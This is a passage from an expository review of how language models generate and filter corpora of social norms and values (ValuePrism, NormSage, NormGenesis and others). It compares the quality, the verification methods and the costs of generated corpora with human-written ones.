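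Comparing lists of equal length is fairer. The version that has the relevance filter and is set to give longer lists averages 11.1 entries, almost the same as the version without the filter. It wins 58.0% of the time, while the unfiltered version wins 51.9%, so by this measure the filter adds about six points. Removing near-duplicates adds 5.5 points without changing the length.

Neither gain is certain. If the 400 judgments per system are treated as independent, two systems need to differ by about seven points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The judgments were also noisy. The two raters, whose instructions told them to go with their gut, agreed on overall preference 57% of the time and on accuracy 46% of the time.

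The 13-point gap between the full system and the model that writes its whole list at once is too large to be due to chance. Both have 3 billion parameters and were trained on the same data. Some of the gap may again come from length, since the second model's lists are shorter, but length can't explain everything, because GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) averaged 8.0 entries, more than GPT-4, yet beat GPT-4 only 39.5% of the time.

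Sorensen and colleagues offer two reasons why Kaleido might beat GPT-4, its teacher. Kaleido is specialized for the task, and it uses a relevance score to judge the values it writes. But the model that writes the list at once is just as specialized and loses to GPT-4, which counts against the first reason. The second reason fits better, but it also means the comparison was uneven, because GPT-4 wrote one list per situation while Kaleido wrote 100 candidates and kept the best. GPT-4 might well have won if it had done the same.

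The raters saw only the names of the values, rights and duties, without the valences or explanations, so mistakes like the one about honking did not affect these results.

### From a list to a verdict

The sum of relevance times valence, which turns a list into a verdict, doesn't have to count every entry as plain support or plain opposition. Kaleido gives a probability for each of the three valences, and one can add these up separately. Here is the lie to the friend again, with invented numbers:

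| Entry | Relevance | Supports | Opposes | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value: honesty | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Value: friend's well-being | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Sum of relevance × probability | | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.25 |

Opposition gets 47% of the total and support gets 38%, so the verdict is narrowly against the lie. Sorensen and colleagues found that the spread was more even for cases that people consider ambiguous or controversial.

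Suppose the list also contains a duty to tell the truth, with a relevance of 0.8 and the same valences as honesty. Opposition rises to 59% and support falls to 27%. The verdict is now clear, although the new entry mostly repeats the one for honesty.

Kaleido can count the same consideration more than once, because it looks for near-duplicates only among entries of the same kind. For "Stealing candy from a baby", it listed respect for others' property as a value, the baby's right to have their property respected, and a duty to respect others' property. All three count against the theft. Even if a right and the matching duty are separate reasons, as one could argue, the verdict depends partly on how many names a consideration has, and property has more than, say, personal enjoyment.

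### Later generated corpora

In *From Stability to Inconsistency*, Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o (2024) to write MFD-LLM, a set of moral dilemmas for testing other models. Each dilemma has six possible actions, one for each of the five moral foundations used in Social Chemistry 101 and one for a sixth, liberty. Moral psychologists helped the researchers develop the writing rules. For instance, all six actions had to be equally compelling, and none could use words that revealed its foundation.

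Jotautaitė and colleagues had GPT-4o write more than 2,500 dilemmas and then grade them on 20 questions based on the rules. They kept 1,079, or at most 43%. One of the authors graded a tenth of the dilemmas by hand and agreed with GPT-4o in over 92% of cases. That is reassuring about the grades, but they acknowledge that using one model to both write and grade the dilemmas may introduce that model's biases.

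The researchers removed 57% of the dilemmas, but not all for poor quality. They also selected for balance, because GPT-4o represented some foundations better than others. Even in the final set, care appears in 1,068 dilemmas and sanctity in 803.

A project that was not about morality went further in selecting for variety. Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2026), in *Synthetic Data Generation for Training Diversified Commonsense Reasoning Models*, built CommonSyn, a corpus of sentences about everyday scenes. Qwen2.5-72B (2024) wrote 12 sentences for each small set of words, such as "bicycle", "ride" and "path". Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) scored each sentence for plausibility, and the researchers discarded those with the lowest scores. They then favored sentences that differed from the others, first among those for the same words and then across the whole corpus. About four of every 12 sentences remained.

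| Corpus | Written by | Raw output | Kept | Basis for selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause-and-effect statements, by West and colleagues | GPT-3 | 6.5 million, without duplicates | 38% at the strictest setting | A critic trained on human judgments |
| ValuePrism, by Sorensen and colleagues | GPT-4 | 218,000 | No removals described | None described |
| MFD-LLM, by Jotautaitė and colleagues | GPT-4o | Over 2,500 | At most 43% | Scores from GPT-4o, and balance |
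| CommonSyn, by Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-72B | About 249,000 | About 33% | Scores from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and variety |

Researchers decide how strictly to filter, so a low share of kept entries doesn't mean that the model wrote badly. West and colleagues could have kept 79% of their statements and still had a higher acceptance rate than the human-written corpus. Who selects the entries matters more, and only the first corpus in the table had a filter trained directly on human judgments of its entries.

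Some projects have a use for poor output. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues, 2025) needed both good and bad moral reasoning to test whether models can tell them apart. Two versions of GPT-4o (2024) wrote difficult scenarios and derived a norm from each of several values. In one scenario, a doctor learns that a terminally ill patient wants help to die, and the value of sanctity yields the norm that he should uphold the sanctity of life. The models then wrote arguments both that an action satisfies the norm and that it violates it, so some were correct and others were plausible but wrong. Human judges rated the reasoning, and their ratings served as the answer key. This design separates values from norms more clearly than ValuePrism does, because it records how a general value leads to a specific instruction in a specific case.

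*Labels have Human Values* (Parappan and Henao, 2026) extends ValuePrism by using GPT-4o-mini (2024) to assign its entries to ten universal human values from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Psychologists checked a sample and agreed with 95% of the assignments.

GPT-4, not human raters, wrote both the labels and the explanations in ValuePrism. Parappan and Henao, who want to model the values behind people's disagreements, nevertheless call its entries "annotations" and cite it as a dataset with "rater rationales". When one entry supports a lie and another opposes it, GPT-4 has listed two considerations in a single answer, as instructed, rather than recorded a disagreement between two people.

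## How are norms extracted from dialogues?

Given a situation, crowdworkers and GPT-4 wrote from memory what people tend to think about it. Researchers can also extract norms from conversations. People rarely state the norms they live by, but they follow them, break them and react when somebody else breaks them. A language model can read a transcript of this behavior and put the norm into words.

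*Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment* (Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues, 2026) uses an example from Denmark to show how much a norm depends on context. People there generally avoid small talk on public transport, but it's fine when the train is late. If researchers asked Danes to list norms, many might mention the silence and forget the exception, which a recording from a delayed train would contain.

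Transcripts also don't record when people enforce a norm by staying silent. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reading the Room* that people often punish a breach with silence, avoidance or exclusion, without saying which rule they are enforcing.

### From five lines of a sitcom to a norm

NormSage, which Fung and colleagues first posted in 2022, extracts norms with GPT-3 (2020). One of its dialogues comes from *Citizen Khan*, a British sitcom about a Pakistani family. Mr Khan wants something that is already booked. He announces that he is a community leader and the next president of a local business association, and when that fails, he demands to see the proper manager. Dave, who has just turned him down, is the manager. The program handles such a scene in five steps:

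1. It cuts the transcript into chunks of five lines. The exchange with Dave fills one chunk.
2. It sends GPT-3 the chunk, a short description of the context, and a question asking for norms. An enhanced version also specifies the form a norm should take, or names the speakers' cultures, which GPT-3 has picked out of the show's Wikipedia summary.
3. It asks GPT-3 whether each candidate is a correct or acceptable social norm, yes or no, and why. The score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The program deletes candidates that score below 0.7.
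4. It asks GPT-3 whether the conversation entails the norm, contradicts it or is irrelevant to it, and deletes candidates with a grounding score below 0.6.
5. It turns each remaining norm into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with the norms already collected. If the cosine similarity to any of them is above 0.95, where 1 means that the two lists point in exactly the same direction, the program drops the new norm as a duplicate.

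The grounding score in step 4 is

g = (P(entails) + P(contradicts)) / (P(entails) + P(contradicts) + P(irrelevant))

Suppose, with invented numbers, that GPT-3 gives "entails" a probability of 0.10, "contradicts" 0.65 and "irrelevant" 0.25. The score is the sum of the first two, since breaking a norm counts as much as following it. Here it is 0.75, so the norm stays.

For the scene with Dave, Fung and colleagues show the norm that it's important to listen to others and give them a chance to speak. GPT-3 marked this norm as contradicted, on the grounds that Mr Khan neither listens to Dave nor lets him speak. That is only half right, since Dave does speak, in three of the five lines. A viewer might sooner think of the norm Dave is enforcing, that being important doesn't entitle anyone to somebody else's booking.

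The verdict can also depend on the speaker. In a scene from *Fresh Off the Boat*, a sitcom about a Taiwanese family in the United States, a boy says he hates his new home and wants to go back, and his mother tells him they have to make the best of it. She follows the norm of making the best of a situation, and he doesn't. On 100 pairs of a dialogue and a norm, GPT-3 chose the correct verdict out of the three 68% of the time when the question was about the whole conversation, and 80% when the question named a speaker.

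NormSage produced about 20,500 distinct norms, taking roughly nine seconds per dialogue. Of these norms, 1,250 are specific to a culture. One is that in India it is polite to offer guests food and drink even if they decline. Another is that Americans commonly have a light lunch, such as a salad or a sandwich. The second describes a habit more than a norm, because Americans don't usually reproach each other for eating a big lunch.

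### How people rated the norms

Fung and colleagues took 100 English dialogues and had ten crowdworkers judge each set of norms, without telling them which method had produced it. The workers rated norms from 1 to 5 on several qualities and picked the best for each dialogue. They could pick more than one, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Source of the norms | Relevance | Well-formedness | Chosen as "best" |
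|---|---|---|---|
| NormSage, enhanced prompts | 4.5 | 4.5 | 70.4% |
| NormSage, basic prompts | 3.9 | 2.8 | 51.3% |
| GPT-3 alone, with no checks | 3.0 | 2.8 | 25.5% |
| GPT-2 XL trained on NormSage's output | 3.8 | 4.2 | 11.9% |
| Rules retrieved from the Moral Integrity Corpus | 3.3 | 3.1 | 7.1% |
| Rules retrieved from Social Chemistry 101 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 6.2% |
| GPT-2 XL trained on Social Chemistry 101 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 0.0% |

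The first three rows are the easiest to compare, because GPT-3 wrote all of those norms for the same dialogues. Adding the checks doubled the share chosen as best, from 25.5% to 51.3%, and the enhanced prompts added another 19 points. Well-formedness stayed at 2.8 when the checks were added, which makes sense because neither check is about wording.

The gap between 70.4% and 6.2% is good evidence that norms written for a dialogue fit it better than norms retrieved from an existing collection. It doesn't show whether GPT-3 writes better norms than people do, because the crowdworkers had a different task. GPT-3 wrote new norms for each dialogue. The workers on Social Chemistry 101 never saw these dialogues. They wrote their rules mainly for forum titles and short stories, and a search program then picked the existing rule that seemed closest to each dialogue. Fung and colleagues attribute the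 older corpora's poor results to the difference between Reddit titles and live conversation. Comparing GPT-3 with people would require asking people to write norms for the same dialogues.

The "best" column also exaggerates the gap. The retrieved rules were almost as relevant as those from basic NormSage (3.8 against 3.9) and much better formed, yet workers chose them about an eighth as often. A small difference in quality can determine nearly every choice if it consistently favors the same method.

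NormSage did about as well on Chinese conversations as on English ones, and it wrote its norms in English for both. The norms' relevance averaged 4.3 for Chinese conversations and 4.5 for English ones, and their correctness was 4.6 for both.

### When the writer is also the checker

Steps 3 and 4 are examples of self-verification, in which a model checks norms that it wrote. Fung and colleagues tested how well this works. They asked crowdworkers to label a sample of NormSage's norms as correct or incorrect, then chose 50 correct and 50 incorrect ones on which at least three workers agreed. Three models checked this set: GPT-3, which had written the norms, T0pp (2022) and BART. T0pp is a sixteenth of GPT-3's size and was trained on many tasks phrased as written instructions. BART is a smaller model that Fung and colleagues had trained to predict the agreement estimates in Social Chemistry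 101.

| Checker | Accuracy | AUC | Quality of explanations, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0pp | 82% | 92.0% | 1.0 |
| GPT-3 | 81% | 85.3% | 4.2 |
| BART, trained on Social Chemistry 101 | 75% | 78.0% | None given |

AUC is the chance that a checker gives a randomly chosen correct norm a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing would get 50%. It matters more than accuracy here because NormSage deletes norms according to their scores. T0pp, a smaller model than GPT-3, had an AUC nearly seven points higher, even though GPT-3 wrote the norms and the two models' accuracy differed by only one norm.

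Fung and colleagues suspect that GPT-3 does worse because it tends to accept content or phrasing that it produced itself. This is plausible, since a false generalization about a country that led GPT-3 to write a norm can also lead it to approve that norm. But the experiment can't rule out that T0pp is simply better at yes-or-no questions. A fairer test would have both models check norms written by people. If GPT-3 still did worse, shared authorship would not be the explanation. Some of the gap may also be due to chance, since there were only 50 norms of each kind.

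T0pp was very poor at writing norms. Workers never chose one of its norms as best, and its explanations for its verdicts were circular. So a model can be good at checking norms without being good at writing them. On grounding, T0pp again had the higher AUC for separating relevant norms from irrelevant ones (94.2% against 91.6%), but its accuracy was lower. It failed to distinguish norms that speakers follow from norms they break, with 29% accuracy on the three-way choice, which is below chance.

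In the grounding test, people preferred GPT-3's explanations to human-written ones in about 40% of cases. The explanations help people review entries, but Fung and colleagues warn that they don't always match the model's verdict or the text they explain.

### Television as a source of norms

Ten of NormSage's 13 sources are scripted, including *Friends*, *Grey's Anatomy* and *The Big Bang Theory*. Chinese text messages, phone calls and online videos supply 1.2 million of the 1.5 million words, but the culture comparisons and most of the English dialogue come from scripts.

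Fung and colleagues chose television because real conversations are private and interesting moments in them are rare. Scripts are also useful for extracting norms because in nearly every scene of a comedy, somebody behaves badly and somebody else objects. But the writers invented both the behaviour and the objection. Jokes about a minority also tend to rely on what the audience already thinks of that minority, and a model cannot distinguish caricature from the other lines by reading the script.

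There is also very little dialogue for some cultures. For the comparison of American and Indian norms, NormSage had 123 turns of speech, or about 25 chunks, from *Outsourced*, a film about an American salesman sent to India.

To test the culture-specific norms, Fung and colleagues looked for pairs that contradict each other. For instance, the Indian norm about guests contradicts the norm that Americans let guests decline. They hid the names of the cultures and asked people familiar with both to match each norm to its culture. People were right 80% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was highest for Western and Muslim norms from *Citizen Khan* (91%) and lowest for African American and white American norms from *Black-ish* (73%). Some of the *Black-ish* pairs were about which group is more likely to discuss controversial topics.

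This shows that the norms are recognizable, but they could still be false. A stereotype would do very well on such a test because it is what people expect of a group. People who rated the norms directly gave them an average of 4.1 out of 5, which is better evidence, but Fung and colleagues acknowledge that some may be stereotypical and recommend expert review.

Kostiuk and colleagues used unscripted dialogue from the Danish radio programme *Sara og Monopolet*, which has run since 2003. Listeners send in dilemmas, and a panel of usually three guests discusses what they should do. In one dilemma, a woman has learned that her partner goes for walks with his former girlfriend and mentions it only when asked. A chain of models transcribed 347 episodes, found where each discussion began, wrote out the dilemma (using GPT-5-mini, 2025) and listed the actions that the panel recommended or advised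 against. This produced 3,023 dilemmas with about eight pieces of advice each. Two annotators checked a sample of the written dilemmas and found invented content in only 1.3% of them.

The task is easier for a model than NormSage's because the guests say outright what somebody should do. But it yields advice about a particular case, which would need another step to become a general norm. Radio is also entertainment, and Kostiuk and colleagues note that producers may prefer unusual dilemmas and that guests may keep controversial opinions to themselves on air.

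None of these sources can show how people expect a machine to talk to them. *Cultural Compass* (2026) therefore checks chatbot conversations for violations of two separate lists of norms, one for how users should behave with other people and one for the chatbot's own tone and style.

### What people decide in later pipelines

In NormSage, people judge samples once the work is finished. Later projects put them in the middle.

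In *LLM-Human Pipeline for Cultural Grounding of Conversations*, Pujari and Goldwasser (2024) used GPT-3.5 to list the Chinese norms that applied to each of about 23,000 Chinese conversations, along with any violations. About 70% of the conversations came from television. This produced about 66,000 descriptions of norms, many with nearly the same meaning.

A program then grouped similar descriptions, and native Chinese annotators picked five to ten that belonged together. Two non-Chinese colleagues helped by keeping the sessions organized. The annotators named each theme and wrote down where it applies, who should follow it and towards whom, and what counts as breaking it. "Respect for authority", for example, applies at work and in the family, and a person breaks it by deliberately defying the decisions of those in charge. The program added similar descriptions to each theme, the annotators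 marked some additions as good or bad, and the program sorted again. This process produced 35 themes, which covered 64% of the descriptions.

People chose the categories, and models did nearly everything else, including most of the checking. Pujari and Goldwasser used human judgments of 726 descriptions to compare two kinds of check. In one, the model reconsidered its own answer. In the other, several copies of GPT-4o-mini (2024) wrote criteria, scored each entry against them and decided whether to keep it.

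| Share judged correct by people | Before checking | After self-verification | After the check with several copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The norm is relevant to the conversation | 81% | 82.2% | 88.4% |
| The norm is under the right theme | 91% | 93.4% | 94.8% |
| The norm is correctly marked as followed or broken | 60.3% | 64.3% | 66.1% |

Self-verification raised relevance by only 1.2 points and discarded 27% of the relevant descriptions. The second check raised relevance by 7.4 points and discarded only about 9% of them. It may have worked better partly because it used a different model from the one that wrote the descriptions. That would fit the NormSage experiment, but Pujari and Goldwasser changed the procedure at the same time, which may also explain the improvement.

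Even after the better check, a third of the binary labels for whether somebody broke a norm were wrong. Two of the paper's examples suggest why. In the first, a mother objects to her son's relationship with a classmate. GPT-3.5 listed the norm that children should obey their parents, but then labeled the mother as violating a norm of respecting children's choices, which wasn't on its list and conflicts with the norm of obedience. In the second, a couple discuss when to go to the hospital for the birth of their baby. The model labeled "respect for elders" as relevant and followed because the conversation involves family roles, although no elder appears in it. A further model judgment rated this label accurate.

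Pujari and Goldwasser also gave the norms to other models as extra context. A small Llama model (2024) then scored 29.8 out of 100 at recognizing emotions in one set of television dialogues, up from 24.7. The context also included details of the setting, so the experiment doesn't show how much the annotators' themes contributed.

Other projects rely more on people for the labels. *CLUE* (2026) trains a model on human labels of norm violations. The labels come from the same research programme that supplied the Chinese chats for NormSage. In *CCBENCH* (2026), a model labelled whether a character in a conversation follows a norm, and its labels matched one human annotator's 78.8% of the time and another's 87.5%. These rates are well above those for the Chinese conversations, but the conversations in *CCBENCH* were designed to signal a norm.

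### From norms to dialogues

Hong, Choi and Kim (2025), in *NormGenesis*, worked in the opposite direction, starting with norms and having GPT-4.1 (2025) write the conversations in English, Chinese and Korean. Each language has 120 norms, ten for each of 12 kinds of interaction, such as apologies, condolences and requests. A language model drafted the Korean norms from South Korean answers to the World Values Survey and adapted the English and Chinese ones from an earlier collection. Native speakers or cultural experts validated all of them.

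GPT-4.1 then wrote scenes in which people follow each norm, break it, or break it and make amends. Its Korean and Chinese drafts had recurring faults. Characters nodded constantly, friends lectured each other about being more careful next time, and the level of politeness shifted mid-conversation. An expert therefore rewrote one scene for each norm, and GPT-4.1 revised the others using the expert's version as an example. This took 1.2 rounds on average. The final corpus contains 10,800 dialogues.

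Ratings of the scenes, averaged over people and a language model, rose sharply for language quality, from 3.59 to 4.91 out of 5 in Korean and from 3.60 to 4.93 in Chinese. Agreement with the intended norm rose less because it was already high, from 4.58 to 4.91 in Korean and from 4.86 to 5.00 in Chinese. So the experts mainly helped make the characters sound like Koreans and Chinese people. Some of the gain might have come from writing a second draft, even without an expert example, and we can't separate the two effects using these scores.

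The corpus also improved other models. Hong and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini (2024) on it and asked native speakers to compare replies without knowing where the replies came from. Korean speakers preferred the trained model's replies to the untrained model's 68% of the time. Chinese speakers preferred the trained model's replies 77% of the time, against 18% for a version trained on the earlier collection and 5% for the untrained model.

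Hong and colleagues also draw conclusions about culture from the dialogues. After a breach, English-speaking characters most often explain, apologize and then offer compensation, Chinese-speaking characters apologize before they explain, and Korean-speaking characters begin with empathy. Because GPT-4.1 wrote the dialogues, this pattern shows how the model portrays apologies in the three languages, and checking its accuracy would require recordings of real apologies. For the same reason, extracting norms from such dialogues would mostly recover the norms that went into writing them.

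### Reading the norm or remembering it

A model that writes a sensible norm after reading a transcript may not have learned it from the transcript. Fung and colleagues describe GPT-3 as answering from its internal knowledge, and it had surely learned the idea that one should listen to others before it processed the transcript with Mr Khan.

Wynn and colleagues invented norms that no model could have learned beforehand. One requires every speaker to say "brimble" instead of "because". The small model Gemma-3 4B (2025) joined two other models as a newcomer to answer difficult exam questions. The other two shared their reasoning only if Gemma's message followed the hidden norm, and otherwise replied "No response." Gemma could see their conversations, and learning the norm was useful because their help improved its answers.

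With only a memory of the last ten debates, the newcomer largely failed to follow the norms, even when it ran on a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet. Results improved when the researchers added a separate component that inferred the norm from the transcripts and edited the newcomer's messages, but varied widely between models and types of norm.

The researchers then gave the other speakers personal habits that nobody enforced. For instance, one might write in lower case while the norm was to include a smiley. The newcomer copied the habits along with the norm. In one case the component's description listed the required symbol, another speaker's favorite symbol and two pet words as rules. Copying became a disadvantage when messages had a limit of 200 words and one habit was to begin with a sonnet, but the newcomer kept copying and did worse at both answering the questions and following the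 norm. Children in comparable experiments copy less when copying puts them at a disadvantage.

These are formatting rules among machines, which are very different from how people treat guests or parents, and a model's background knowledge does help with human conversation. But the same confusion of habits with norms put an entry about Americans eating a light lunch into NormSage's collection.

*LoSoNA* (2026) uses a control that would also suit norm extraction. The paper presents models with invented group chats in which the members follow an unstated norm. *LoSoNA* first ran each chat without the members' demonstrations and dropped the cases in which models followed the norm anyway, then checked the rest by hand and kept 38. Researchers could similarly give GPT-3 the summary of a television show without the dialogue and see how many of NormSage's norms it still writes.

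## How much cheaper is generation, and what does the scale buy?

In 2021, West and colleagues estimated the cost of generating their corpus of everyday causes and effects, and the cost of paying crowdworkers to write ATOMIC, the corpus they modeled it on.

| | Written by people | Written by GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Statements | 608,936 | 6,456,300 |
| Estimated total cost | $40,000 | $6,000 |
| Estimated cost per statement | $0.06 | $0.001 |

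GPT-3 produced more than ten times as many statements as ATOMIC's crowdworkers for about a seventh of the money. The paper calls its cost estimate for ATOMIC conservative, so the true gap may be wider. The low price for GPT-3 also depended on using a smaller, cheaper version, Curie, for most of the work. The largest version wrote the events, but Curie wrote the continuations, because running the largest version nearly 12 million times would have cost too much.

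The cost per statement does not account for quality. ATOMIC's acceptance rate of 86.8% raises its cost to about 7.6 cents per acceptable statement. GPT-3's cost must also include the filter. West and colleagues paid raters $0.17 per task, so the 10,000 judgments that trained the filter cost at most $1,700. The total of $7,700 comes to about 0.3 cents for each acceptable statement among the 2.5 million that passed the strictest filter. Generation was still about 24 times cheaper, although most of what GPT-3 wrote was discarded.

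### Prices and speeds of their time

When Fung and colleagues built NormSage, GPT-3 cost $0.06 per 1,000 tokens (a token is usually a word or part of one). NormSage took 8.6 seconds per dialogue to find norms and 3.8 seconds to check a norm against a dialogue. They say it was over ten times faster than human annotators and also cheaper, but they give no price for the human work.

If a person needs at least 86 seconds per dialogue, then at the $15 an hour that Fung and colleagues paid their raters, each dialogue costs at least about 36 cents. That would have bought 6,000 tokens from GPT-3. NormSage probably used fewer per dialogue because its dialogues are only five lines long, although it resends the dialogue each time it checks a norm. The claim that GPT-3 was cheaper is plausible, but the margin may have been modest at 2022 prices.

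Limits on access to a model could also matter more than its speed. Fung and colleagues kept using GPT-3 after GPT-4 came out because they could send GPT-4 only 25 requests every three hours. Under that limit, 31,000 situations would have taken about five months.

Sorensen and colleagues, who evidently had better access to GPT-4, give the most complete account of costs:

| Expense | Cost |
|---|---|
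| GPT-4 writes all 218,000 entries | $1,043.80 |
| Three people check the entries for a tenth of the situations | $4,680.00 |
| 613 people from varied backgrounds say whether they agree with a sample | $3,562.95 |
| People compare lists from Kaleido and GPT-4 | $3,168.00 |
| People rate relevance, valences and explanations from several models | $842.40 |

Generating the text with GPT-4 cost about half a cent per entry and accounts for 8% of this total. Leaving out the last two rows, which cover tests of models and not of the corpus, raises that share to only 11%. The table excludes the researchers' own time, including the time they spent experimenting with prompts.

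### A budget for 218,000 entries

Sorensen and colleagues give no figure for what crowdworkers would have cost as writers. Here is a rough budget for a corpus of the same size, with these assumptions:

- For each of 31,000 situations, the model reads 3,000 tokens and writes 500.
- Reading costs $2 per million tokens, and writing costs $10. These are round numbers chosen for illustration, not any company's price list.
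- Three people check each sampled entry, taking 30 seconds each.
- If people write the entries instead, each entry takes one minute.
- Everybody earns $15 an hour.

Generating the entries with the model costs $341, of which $186 is for 93 million input tokens and $155 is for 15.5 million output tokens. Checking a tenth of the entries takes 545 hours and costs $8,175. Having people write all the entries costs $54,500.

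If s is the share of entries that people check, the generated corpus costs

C(s) = $341 + s × $81,750

A human-written corpus needs checking too, since raters rejected some of ATOMIC. The last two columns therefore apply the same check to both.

| Share checked | Cost of the check | Generated corpus, total | Human-written corpus, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $341 | $54,500 |
| 1% | $818 | $1,159 | $55,318 |
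| 10% | $8,175 | $8,516 | $62,675 |
| 50% | $40,875 | $41,216 | $95,375 |
| 100% | $81,750 | $82,091 | $136,250 |

When both corpora are checked at the same rate, generation saves about $54,000, but the cost ratio shrinks as the rate rises. The human-written corpus costs 160 times as much as the generated one with no checks, seven times as much with a 10% check, and less than twice as much with a full check. If researchers check only the generated entries and trust the human ones, the saving disappears once they check about 66% of the generated entries.

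Three people can judge a random sample of 1,000 entries for $375, which is enough to estimate the acceptance rate to within about two or three percentage points, however large the corpus is. Removing the bad entries by hand requires reading the whole corpus. A compromise is to train a filter, as West and colleagues did. Having 10,000 entries judged once each would cost $1,250 here, and the filter could then screen the other 208,000.

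The assumptions about workers' pay and speed matter most. Sorensen and colleagues paid $4,680 for their check, less than the estimated $8,175, probably because their raters judged all the entries for a situation together. At ATOMIC's price of 6 cents per entry, writing the corpus by hand would cost about $13,000 instead of $54,500. But a typical ATOMIC entry is only a phrase of about five words, while a ValuePrism entry also needs a valence and an explanation, so even a minute per entry may be too little. NormBank's crowdworkers earned a median of $30 an hour, which would double every human cost in the table.

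The price of the model matters much less. ValuePrism's instructions to GPT-4 are about 450 words, so 3,000 tokens is a generous allowance. But many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and customers usually pay for those tokens. An extra 5,000 tokens per situation would add $1,550, still far less than the 10% check. At the price Fung and colleagues paid for GPT-3, however, the original 3,500 tokens per situation would cost $6,510 in total, nearly as much as that check.

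### What a larger corpus buys

A larger corpus can cover more situations. GPT-3 wrote 165,000 events for West and colleagues, while ATOMIC has 6,200. But a larger corpus doesn't always cover more situations. ValuePrism's situations came from visitors to the Delphi demo, and GPT-4 only added entries to them.

Generating statements at scale also lets researchers discard the weaker ones. West and colleagues tried two weaker models, GPT-J (2021) and a version of T5 with 11 billion parameters, which researchers can run on their own machines without paying per token. People judged 71.7% of GPT-J's statements and 64.7% of T5's valid. After a filter removed the worst 70%, the figures rose to 87.8% and 92.2%. The filtered figures come from about 90 statements each, so the difference between the two models means little, but both improved a great deal. A research group could therefore generate more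 statements than it needs with a cheap model and keep the best third.

Researchers can also use a large corpus to train a small student model, which they can run themselves instead of paying for each answer. At an assumed $2 per processor-hour, Kaleido's 19 hours of training on two processors would cost $76, not counting the other versions trained to find good settings. Even a version with 220 million parameters could tell GPT-4's entries from borrowed ones 83.5% of the time, not far below the main version's 88.4%. The version with 11 billion parameters reached 89.1%.

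More entries don't necessarily mean more values. The 97,700 values in ValuePrism have only 4,200 distinct names, so someone who wanted a list of what people care about would get 4,200 items. Some repetition is appropriate, because a value like honesty bears on many situations and Kaleido has to learn which ones.

### When more text stops helping

West and colleagues' student models did better when trained on less but cleaner text. Even a filter below its strictest setting, which cut the corpus from 6.5 million to 4.4 million statements, raised the student's acceptance rate from 78.4% to 82.9%. The judgments used to build the filter cost at most $1,700 and helped the student more than the two million statements the filter removed.

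More recent work found similar results. Zhang and colleagues trained students on 40,000 generated sentences about everyday scenes, covering between 5,000 and 20,000 sets of words. Quadrupling the number of sets raised the main quality score only from 43.4 to 43.8 out of 100, and the score for 15,000 sets was lower than either. They also compared a student trained on all 12 sentences per set with one trained on the roughly four that their selection method kept. The full pool, with about three times as much text, gave slightly higher quality (47.2 against 44.7) but less varied output (31.4 against 34.2), so whether it was better depends on whether a researcher values quality or variety more.

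Returns start to diminish at very different points in different tasks. In mathematical reasoning, *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) reports that gains shrink only beyond about 300 billion tokens, which is about 19,000 times as much text as the model writes in the budget above. Larger models reach their best performance with fewer tokens. *Synthetic Data Alone is Enough?* (2026) describes models trained on generated images of faces to recognize rare childhood diseases. Their accuracy typically peaked at 6,000 to 8,000 images and had often fallen once the set reached 10,000. The paper suggests that the method had ranked the images and used the best ones first, so larger sets also contained worse images.

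We can't tell from either number how many norms are enough. The second case suggests that performance can fall because a bigger corpus may include more poor entries, as it did for West and colleagues.

It may help more to choose what to generate. In *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice*, Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025) generated images that the student model found challenging, instead of generating a large set and pruning it. They outperformed earlier methods with 3.4 times fewer generated images on a test with 100 image categories, and with eight times fewer on one with 1,000. For norms, one could similarly generate entries for situations that a student model handles badly, such as showing a picture to a blind child. But somebody would first have to notice those failures, and Kaleido's scores did not reveal the one involving the blind child.

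### When a few human entries are worth more

*A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way* (2024) measures how performance changes as generated examples replace human ones in a training set of fixed size. On almost all of its datasets, performance dropped only slightly until 90% of the examples were generated, then fell considerably. Training on generated data alone was always worse than training on the same amount of human data. In sets of 5,000 examples, replacing 125 generated examples with human ones reliably made models better at checking facts and answering questions.

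If each entry takes a minute to write, 125 human entries cost about $31, and the same share (2.5%) of the 218,000 entries would cost about $1,400. Having people write a tenth of the entries would cost $5,450, less than having three people check a tenth. A project with a fixed budget might do better to spend part of its checking money on human-written entries. But the experiments involved facts and questions with known answers, so the share of human entries that would help with norms could be quite different.

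AI companies also continue to pay for some kinds of human data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book about training models on people's judgments, reports that academic studies find generated preference data works about as well as human preference data, but leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. According to the book, generated data in general replaces human data where models are more reliable than people, while people remain essential for establishing what is true. People's own answers establish what they find acceptable, and a model can at best predict those answers.

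But human data isn't always better for training. Zhang and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B (2024) scored 44.7 for quality after training on their generated sentences and 27.2 after training on CommonGen, an older crowdsourced collection. CommonGen is somewhat smaller and contains near-duplicates and incomplete sentences. GPT-4o (2024) judged the results, but its choices agreed with people's 81.6% of the time, and the gap between the two scores is large.

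Much of the variety in the generated sentences still came from CommonGen. When the researchers asked a model to invent 20,000 sets of words from scratch, it used only 805 different words, compared with 3,677 in CommonGen's sets. When the model started each set with two words from a CommonGen set and added its own, it used 4,260.

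## How can anyone tell whether generated norms are good?

A generated corpus can contain bad entries or lack good ones. Most checks are for bad entries, because a rater can judge an entry in seconds, while finding a gap requires thinking of an entry that is missing. Sorensen and colleagues checked ValuePrism for both problems and published enough detail for others to work out what their checks measured.

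### Approval by raters

In the main check, three crowdworkers read GPT-4's output for each of about 3,000 situations, a tenth of the corpus. They marked whether each entry was good, meaning relevant, sensible and reasonable, and whether its valence was correct. All three approved 91% of the entries and 87% of the valences. Counted individually, 97% of the ratings of entries and 95% of the ratings of valences were favorable.

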